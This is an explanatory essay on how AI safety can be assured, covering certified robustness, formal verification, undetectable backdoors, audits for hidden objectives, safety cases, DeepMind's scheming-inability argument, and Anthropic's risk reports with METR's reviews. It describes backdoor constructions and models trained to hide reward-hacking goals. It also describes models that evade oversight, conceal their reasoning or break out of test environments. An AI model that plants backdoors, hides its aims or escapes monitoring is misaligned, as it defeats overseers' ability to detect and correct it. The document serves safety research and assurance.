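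The tester still has to estimate p by sampling. If all of 299 noisy copies get the same label, she can be 95 per cent confident that p is at least 0.99. If all of 100,000 copies do, she can be equally confident that p is at least 0.99997, and the radius rises from 1.16 to about 2.0. The arithmetic is the same as in the rule of three, but she no longer has to hope that her sample resembles real use, because she generates the noise herself and knows its distribution exactly. The theorem turns her result about random noise into a guarantee against a deliberate attacker, with a remaining 5 per cent risk of error that comes from the sampling.

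The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 255, a distance of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 each or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

| Radius | Noise (σ) | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified at that radius |
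|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Adding more noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise. The smoothed classifier is slow because every answer requires many passes through the network. The theorem guarantees only that the label won't change, so if the network labels a lorry as a bus, smoothing may guarantee the wrong label.

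"Causes no harm" has no such formula because harm doesn't depend on how far one input is from another. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes its text but reverses its meaning, and two requests for the salary list may have no words in common. A reply from the office assistant may be harmless when the personnel manager reads it but harmful if she forwards it. A proof that the assistant does no harm would need a precise definition of harm and a description of what happens after the assistant replies.

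### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes supplying both of these through a framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

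For the office assistant, the specification might require that nobody learns a colleague's salary unless they are entitled to know it. The world model would have to cover who reads each shared mailbox, what the mail server does with forwarded messages and what a reader could work out from a team's average pay. The verifier would have to show that no action the assistant might take violates the specification in that model.

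Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the first two parts by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. Engineers already write good specifications for limited tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things.

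Proving that a chatbot will never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

The proof also depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000.

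In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that such proofs will not protect against the most serious threats from AI in the near future. Proofs apply to symbols, and engineers have no complete set of rules for the physical world. His example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose makers used a verification tool on its landing software. The tool could show that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk.

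His other objections are about how much detail a world model would need. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a machine for making DNA will not produce harmful sequences. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A model of the body would also need accurate starting data, and researchers at Google took years to map a millionth of one human brain.

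Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and it can cover human behaviour by allowing a wide range of actions and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. Every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that accurate world models must be possible if such plans are. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to account for every plan.

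Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal and was one of the people Dickson criticized, replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are provably safe. He wanted to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks, for example with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. A reader of Dickson's essay made a similar point about DNA. The reader was thinking of a proposal for a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body.

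These replies defend the narrower claims. A machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and engineers could prove that it always does so correctly, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. The broader claim, that a general-purpose assistant does no harm anywhere, still cannot be proved. Even proving that the assistant never triggers an unknown fault in another firm's server would require a model of that server.

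### When AI writes the proofs

Dickson also argued that advances in AI would not help much with these models until it was too late, whereas Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026. The forecasts were right about proving theorems. AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics and write many of the proofs in languages such as Lean, where a small program checks every step.

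AI can also write the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made one, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 contest, answering 3,108 questions in the main track compared with the winner's 3,164, and had no incorrect results.

A proof checker lets people use work from an AI system that nobody trusts. If the system gives them a program with an incorrect proof, the checker rejects the proof. The supplier of the office assistant could ask a model to write the small program that controls the assistant's access to the files, together with a proof that the program respects each user's permissions. A person would then have to read the specification, which might be a page long, but not the code or the proof.

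That person's job becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. A specification might forbid the assistant from sending people records they aren't allowed to open. A reply that gives a salary as "a little over sixty thousand" contains no record, so it would satisfy the specification while revealing the salary. An AI system trying to produce something that passes the check may well find such gaps. More capable AI can also help write specifications and world models, but no checker can confirm that a specification captures what people meant or that a world model matches the world.

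Some advocates hope to turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program and then prove things about that program. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that converted the procedure learned by a small network trained to add numbers into Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data. The talk calls this a toy example, and nobody has an exact specification for most of what a language model does. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself, partly because developers who gave up general-purpose AI for verified tools could not compete.

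### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Someone who trained the office assistant might have taught it to release any file when an email contains a secret code. Random tests would almost certainly miss this, so the firm might hope to find the backdoor by examining the model's weights.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this hope can fail. One of their methods works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that checks small details of the input for a valid signature and changes the answer when it finds one. Testers who lack the key and can only submit inputs have no feasible way to find one that triggers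 the backdoor. However, someone who can read the weights might notice the added component.

The other method works even against an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can change the network's answer by altering the input slightly. The inspector can't feasibly distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, provided that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve.

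Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because solving it would also solve long-standing problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a faster quantum attack on certain problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. The backdoor relies on problems about general lattices, so the attack doesn't appear to affect it. The signature method works with any secure signature scheme, so it doesn't need lattices. Even if someone solved the general lattice problems, inspectors could detect only the backdoors that rely on them.

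Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no inspection method can find every backdoor unless the cryptography fails. They didn't show that any model in use has such a backdoor, or that their second method works on language models. A developer may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Averaging a classifier's answers over random noise added to the input, much as in randomised smoothing, cancels any trigger that depends on a small enough change. This wouldn't help the firm if the trigger were a sentence in an email.

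If the weights can hide a backdoor, a developer might screen the training data instead, but a clean result doesn't prove that the resulting model is safe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. The developer therefore needs to examine the trained model as well.

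### Auditing games

Developers can measure how well such examinations work by planting something for auditors to find, as with planted bugs. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and these scores can have systematic errors. The researchers gave a model documents describing 52 invented errors, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had seen only in the documents. Its hidden goal was to get high scores from the reward model, and it had learned not to reveal this when asked.

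Four teams investigated without knowing what the goal was. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searches of the training data, unusual prompts and sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal signals into thousands of components that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send requests and read the replies, and it did not find the goal.

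At 95 per cent confidence, three successes out of three are consistent with a detection probability as low as 37 per cent. All the teams also examined the same model, so the result shows little about other hidden goals. Access to the training data may have been especially helpful, because the data included documents about the errors the model was exploiting. There might be no such documents for a goal that emerged by accident. The fourth team's failure matters to outside auditors, who often have only the access that team had.

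Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) reported that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, rising to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Agents can repeat an audit cheaply, but a developer whose agents find nothing may well have missed a goal like this one.

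In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. Their auditing agent did best with tools that only needed the models' replies. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but several that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. How the researchers planted the behaviour also made a large difference. It was easier to find in models that had learned it from documents than in those that had learned it from examples, and harder still to find in models that were also trained not to confess. A detection probability measured with one method of planting may therefore be much too high for another, and nobody knows which method produces behaviour most like misalignment that arises by accident.

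### Interpretability as evidence of absence

Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the field is unlikely to provide high confidence that a model is not deceptive. He points out that current tools explain only part of what happens inside a model. Sparse autoencoders, for example, leave some of the signal unexplained, and the components they find don't always mean what researchers think. If an inspection finds no sign of deception, the deception may be in the part the tools missed. Researchers also have no agreed account of what deception would look like inside a network, and tools that work on one model design may not work on the next.

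Nanda doesn't think testing behaviour will provide high confidence either, since a capable model might recognise the tests. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of protection. Researchers can use it to investigate strange behaviour, to build low-compute monitors of a model's internal signals, and to find out whether a model has recognised a test, as Anthropic does in its audits.

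An imperfect check can still be valuable if it catches failures that other checks miss. Suppose a red team searches the office assistant for a hidden tendency to leak and finds nothing, which lowers the chance that it has one from 10 to about 4 per cent. If inspecting the model's internals would catch half of the cases that the red team misses, an inspection that also finds nothing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. But if the inspection catches only what the red team would have found, the chance stays at about 4 per cent. The firm can estimate this overlap by planting leaks in models, having the red team and the inspectors examine the same models separately, and counting how many of the leaks that the red team misses are found by the inspectors.

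## Writing the argument for safety and having it reviewed

By now the firm may have a proof about the program that guards its files, 30,000 clean tests, a red team's report and an inspection of the model's internals. Its board wants to know whether to connect the merger folder, and no single result is enough to decide that. A safety case combines the results into one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, count six British industries that use safety cases and explain how AI developers could write them.

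A safety case begins with a top claim. The firm's might be that, over the next six months, the assistant is unlikely to disclose a merger paper to anyone outside the deal team. "Unlikely" needs a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide what risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example limit on the chance of a catastrophe during a set period of use, and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes.

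The author then splits the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The access program gives records only to people who may open them | A machine-checked proof | The specification doesn't cover email attachments |
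| The permissions on the merger folder are correct | An audit by the IT department | Someone adds a new employee to the wrong group after the audit |
| The assistant doesn't forward the deal team's papers to the wrong people | 30,000 clean tests | The grader misses leaks in paraphrase |
| Outsiders can't trick the assistant into sending papers | 60 hours of red-teaming with no leak | An attacker spends 200 hours |
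| The assistant behaves in use as it did in the tests | Replayed conversations and live monitoring | The assistant recognised the tests |

The author can answer a defeater with more evidence, add a safeguard, or narrow the claim. If none of these resolves the doubt, it stays in the case, where the board can see it. A folder of test reports has no obvious place for a doubt like the one about the grader, since the team that ran the tests may consider its report complete.

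### How doubt adds up

Suppose the board is 95 per cent sure of each of the five sub-claims. If the argument needs all five and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. With 20 such sub-claims it would be 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole argument, the board would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each of the five.

Real sub-claims are seldom independent. The board's confidence in the whole argument could be as high as 95 per cent, if all five are true or false together, or as low as 75 per cent, if no two can be false at once.

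The 77 per cent is the chance that the argument is sound. The chance that the papers stay secret is higher, because a false sub-claim doesn't always lead to a leak. A folder with the wrong permissions, for example, does no harm if nobody outside the deal team ever asks about the merger. If a false sub-claim leads to a leak one time in ten, and there is no leak when all five are true, the chance of a leak is about 2.3 per cent. To get that down to 0.1 per cent, the board would have to be 99 per cent sure of the whole argument, which means being about 99.8 per cent sure of each sub-claim. A red team that has been measured on only 20 planted leaks is unlikely to justify that much confidence.

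Adding a second argument for the same conclusion helps more than refining the first. If two independent arguments are each 77 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that at least one of them is sound is about 95 per cent. If both depend on the sub-claim that the assistant behaves in use as it did in tests, that chance drops to about 92 per cent, and it cannot exceed the board's confidence in the sub-claim.

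### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Clymer and colleagues group safety arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. They call the last type deference.

An inability argument has six steps:

1. A red team lists the ways in which users or the AI system could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the system, for instance if its weights were public.
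2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that can't do them can't carry out those plans either.
3. The system fails the tasks even after further training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or the developer modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the system are.

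Only step 3 is a test result. Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions, about the list of threats, the proxy tasks and elicitation, correspond roughly to steps 6, 2 and 4. Clymer and colleagues think step 6 could be hard to justify, because outsiders keep building better software around existing models and no red team will anticipate all of it. They suggest that a developer either argue that these improvements will be small or promise to track them and reassess the system. They also rank the kinds of training used in step 3. Failure to learn a task from good demonstrations is strong evidence that a model can't do it, at least by the methods demonstrated, and failure to learn it from rewards alone is weaker evidence.

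A control argument follows the same steps with the safeguards switched on. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will try the most dangerous plan they can, and has a red team show that the safeguards stop it. The program between the assistant and the firm's files would belong in a control argument because it works however badly the model behaves.

To make a trustworthiness argument, the developer has to show that the system behaves as intended in reliable tests and will continue to do so in use. Clymer and colleagues name two obstacles. Users together may try much harder to break the system than the testers did, and some dangerous inputs may be too rare for any test to include. For a deference argument, the developer must also first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

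Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these types in the order given here as AI becomes more capable. Inability is the simplest to argue, but it stops being true as capabilities grow. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use each one, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three criteria.

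### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit inability argument. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

Phuong and colleagues made an argument with two parts. The first is a theory that, to cause severe harm by scheming, a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. The second is the claim that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. They supported the theory with published research and their own analysis of threats, and the claim about Gemini with tests on proxy tasks.

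Requiring both abilities makes the claim about Gemini easier to defend. If DeepMind was 90 per cent sure that Gemini lacked stealth and 90 per cent sure that it lacked awareness, and the judgements were independent, it could be 99 per cent sure that Gemini lacked at least one. But if DeepMind was only 80 per cent sure of the theory that both are required, it could be only about 79 per cent sure of the whole argument, and better tests of Gemini could raise that figure to at most 80 per cent.

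*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports an outside review of DeepMind's argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Two of the reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed reasons to doubt each step (called defeaters), and then criticised each other's work.

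Much of what the reviewers found concerned the top claim. Phuong and colleagues had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "the AI model" meant the network alone or also the tools, memory and filters around it. The case covered "internal deployment", which might mean use by some DeepMind researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, so a board deciding who could use Gemini could not have told which of these the case covered.

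The reviewers then looked for counter-examples to the theory. Phuong and colleagues had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at hiding what they do, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. In July 2024, however, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, a single bad change got through the company's ordinary checks without anyone hiding it.

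The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, and an AI that wanted to cause such an outage would still have to disguise its change as harmless. But getting one change past a busy colleague takes much less skill than deceiving a company for months. DeepMind could reply that the world recovered from both incidents. Elsewhere it has defined severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and by that standard neither might count. The theory is easier to defend if "severe" means something close to a global catastrophe, but then the case gives no assurance about a $2 billion outage.

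The published support for the theory was also thin. Phuong and colleagues cited "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about human employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. The cited research on situational awareness supported the claim that this ability matters and comes in degrees, but not the stronger claim that a scheming AI must have a certain minimum of it.

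The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases, which are arguments against the original case's conclusion, set out as formally as the case itself. One was the objection to relying on black-box tests alone. The reviewers also identified ways severe harm could occur that the case had left out. For example, a model might merely be unreliable in an important job, or it might weaken a safeguard that its successor then exploits.

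DeepMind had little part in the review beyond clarifying what it meant by the top claim before the work began and having the chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it as a research exercise. Some gaps, such as the missing risk assessments that engineers would expect with a safety case, matter much less if it was an exercise. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument, because they could not have found these defeaters otherwise.

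### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic publishes similar arguments but calls them risk reports, which estimate whatever risk there is, rather than safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the term "safety case" might imply that the company had achieved a level of risk set in advance.

That pilot, which was mainly about Claude Opus 4, relied on three general claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. A year later models could do tasks that take a person days, so Anthropic could no longer use the first claim.

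Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. The report contains eight claims about misalignment. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains how they fit together.

| | Claim | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models probably can't evade oversight in secret to any great extent | Most of the other claims depend on this one |
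| 2 | Known misalignment will do little harm | The misbehaviour seen so far came from trying too hard at a task |
| 3 | Severe misalignment across most situations, still undetected, is very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments, the training process and alignment tests |
| 4 | Severe misalignment limited to certain situations will do little harm | Similar but weaker evidence, and models' limited abilities |
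| 5 | Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | A model would have to try repeatedly, and someone would notice |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3 | Anthropic relies more on claim 3 |
| 7 | The list of threats is good enough | Careful thought about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | Planting it undetected is hard, and few people would want to |

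The threats are eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, escaping onto outside computers and undermining decisions within governments. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic in effect multiplies the chance that it exists by the harm it would do if nobody intervened and by the chance that safeguards fail. The estimate can be low even if one of these is high. For example, Anthropic accepts that the kinds of misalignment it has already seen exist, but argues that the other two quantities are small.

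Claim 1 matters most because several of the other claims infer that a problem is probably absent from the fact that Anthropic has not seen it, and that holds only if Anthropic would have seen it. If a search has a 90 per cent chance of detecting hidden misalignment, finding nothing reduces a 10 per cent chance that it exists to about 1 per cent. If models could evade oversight and the real detection probability was 10 per cent, the chance would still be about 9 per cent. A mistake about claim 1 would therefore weaken the evidence for claims 2 to 5 together, and the 77 per cent figure would not apply, because it came from multiplying the probabilities as if the claims were independent.

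There is independent reason to worry about this claim. Anthropic disclosed that it had put a good deal of grading pressure on its models' written reasoning, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Training that rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning may teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts.

Claim 5 includes a chain of four steps. A model that meant harm would probably make several attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic is watching, the company would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably stop the harm. If "probably" means 80 per cent at each step, the chance that all four hold is 41 per cent. This figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because a model that tries 20 times gives the monitors 20 chances to catch it, so Anthropic may be much more than 80 per cent likely to notice. The assumption that the model would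 make several attempts is harder to defend. A single faulty update caused the CrowdStrike outage, and a model looking for a similar weakness could wait for a good one and try once.

*making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds some of the support weak. It says Anthropic offers little more for claim 7 than a statement that it tried its best to think of threats. Claim 3 rests partly on an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model to be broadly misaligned and the model's misbehaviour was easy to see. Accidental misalignment might be subtler, and Anthropic became less confident in this evidence after a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When the report came out, Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise, so claim 2 rested on an incomplete record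 of known misalignment.

Anthropic itself states four limitations. Models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and they may recognise tests more often. Abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Each is a defeater for at least one of the eight claims, and Anthropic leaves all four unresolved.

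In February 2026 Anthropic called this risk "very low". In August it raised the estimate to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the increase to the recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. Neither term is a number, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold. The revision shows that evidence from outside the formal tests can change the conclusion.

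### METR's verdict

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

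METR and Anthropic agreed on the conclusion but not on why it was true. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR accepted an inability argument and found the control and trustworthiness arguments too weak to replace it. An inability argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so agreement that risk was low in July 2026 gives little reason to expect the same a year later. Anthropic's methods would have to improve just to maintain the same overall level of assurance.

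METR had also become more critical since the pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR scored each claim separately and agreed or mostly agreed with all of them. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down. METR thought this was unlikely in a model of such limited ability, and not a significant danger. The objection is stronger for a model that can do a great deal without writing its reasoning down.

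The earlier review also shows that reviewers can improve an argument before the public sees it. METR's draft review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report and answered questions, METR's final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR saw unredacted drafts, put written questions to the company and interviewed key employees. For the October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have to take into account that a harsher review might never have appeared.

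### Arguing against one's own case

Critics objected to safety cases as a method long before AI developers adopted them. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Engineers will look for evidence of safety if they have to show that a system is safe, but for hazards if they have to show that it is dangerous, and they may interpret the same facts quite differently depending on the task.

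In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. He recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" instead.

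AI developers are open to the same bias because they write their own safety cases and usually want to release the system. The argument that "our earlier models caused no catastrophe" resembles the assumption about the Nimrod. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to support claim 3.

Those who favour safety cases reply that someone else should argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" against the AI system alongside each safety case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case accept that developers' bias and incentives can distort the argument, and suggest outside review as a partial remedy. Their own review supports this, since in four person-months they found a counter-example that DeepMind had either missed or thought irrelevant. A written argument also gives critics specific claims to dispute. CrowdStrike could be used against DeepMind's theory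 only because DeepMind had published more than test scores.

OpenAI has tried to build the opposing side into its own procedures. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines the company published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training as well as release because a model can do harm while it is learning, as OpenAI found when some of its models broke out of a test environment.

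According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and estimates the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI is also to have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs at once if someone later finds a defeater, meaning a flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before release.

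The dissenter and the leaders who hold the vetoes are still employees. The guidelines also call for giving auditors enough access to check whether a case is valid. Earlier in September, OpenAI had said that it would let outside organisations assess safety while models were still in training and development, according to one news outlet. Outside review can fail too. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for endorsing the work without checking it properly.

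An assessor who sees only the finished document depends on the developer's choice of evidence. Embedding outside assessors in the company is meant to reduce this dependence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have desks in its offices and almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their published analysis of risk. The company can still redact confidential information, including for competitive reasons. Assessors who share an office with the people they assess may also come to share their assumptions, and they can stay only as long as the company allows.

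Better access has already led METR to disagree more sharply with Anthropic. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for the assessment behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The section was about AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But Anthropic had reported that its models had not yet reached the early-warning threshold for such a speed-up, and METR, having seen the data, thought it plausible that they had.

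## Deciding on release when danger cannot be ruled out and rivals are close

People usually have to decide on a release while some doubts remain. The firm's board may conclude from the office assistant's safety case that the merger papers are probably safe, but the case can't show that an attacker with 200 hours would fail. The board's decision then depends on where it puts the burden of proof. On the same evidence, it will connect the merger folder if it allows access unless someone demonstrates a danger, but leave it disconnected if it requires a demonstration of safety first.

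### The burden of proof

Under a permissive rule, a developer may release a system unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Companies sell most software this way. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a regulator that insisted on proof would keep every such model off the market, including the harmless ones. Delay can also do harm. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and defenders can't use a model for this until they have access to it.

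Under a precautionary rule, the developer must show that the system is safe enough before releasing it, as the makers of medicines and airliners must. This makes most sense for irreversible harms such as a pandemic, since a firm can recover from a late release. The developer also knows the system best and can gather the evidence most easily. Under a permissive rule, a developer benefits from not testing, because the less it tests, the less danger it finds and the sooner it can release. Under a precautionary rule, a developer that skipped testing would have no evidence to offer, although developers might still choose tests that their models were sure to pass.

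The better rule depends on the cost of a false alarm, which delays a safe model, and the cost of a miss, which releases a dangerous one. Suppose a delay costs $500 million and gives the developer enough time to find and fix any danger, while releasing a dangerous model would cost $200 billion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, counts economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars as severe harm. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of danger is above 0.25 per cent ($500 million divided by $200 billion). At a 2 per cent chance, a developer that always waited would delay 49 safe models for every dangerous one. The 50 delays would cost $25 billion and prevent a loss of $200 billion.

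So a developer can be right to hold back a model that is very probably safe, if the worst outcome is severe enough. But if the worst outcome is minor, such as someone seeing the canteen rota, the chance of harm would have to be very high to justify holding the model back, and waiting for proof of safety would be unreasonable.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have adopted a compromise based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. If tests can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds the safeguards anyway. If the model hasn't crossed it, adding unnecessary safeguards usually harms the developer much less than not releasing the model would.

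In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stronger safety standard, meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. The standard included stronger protection against theft of the weights, and classifiers, which are programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic didn't apply the standard to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, because it could still rule out the ability in that model.

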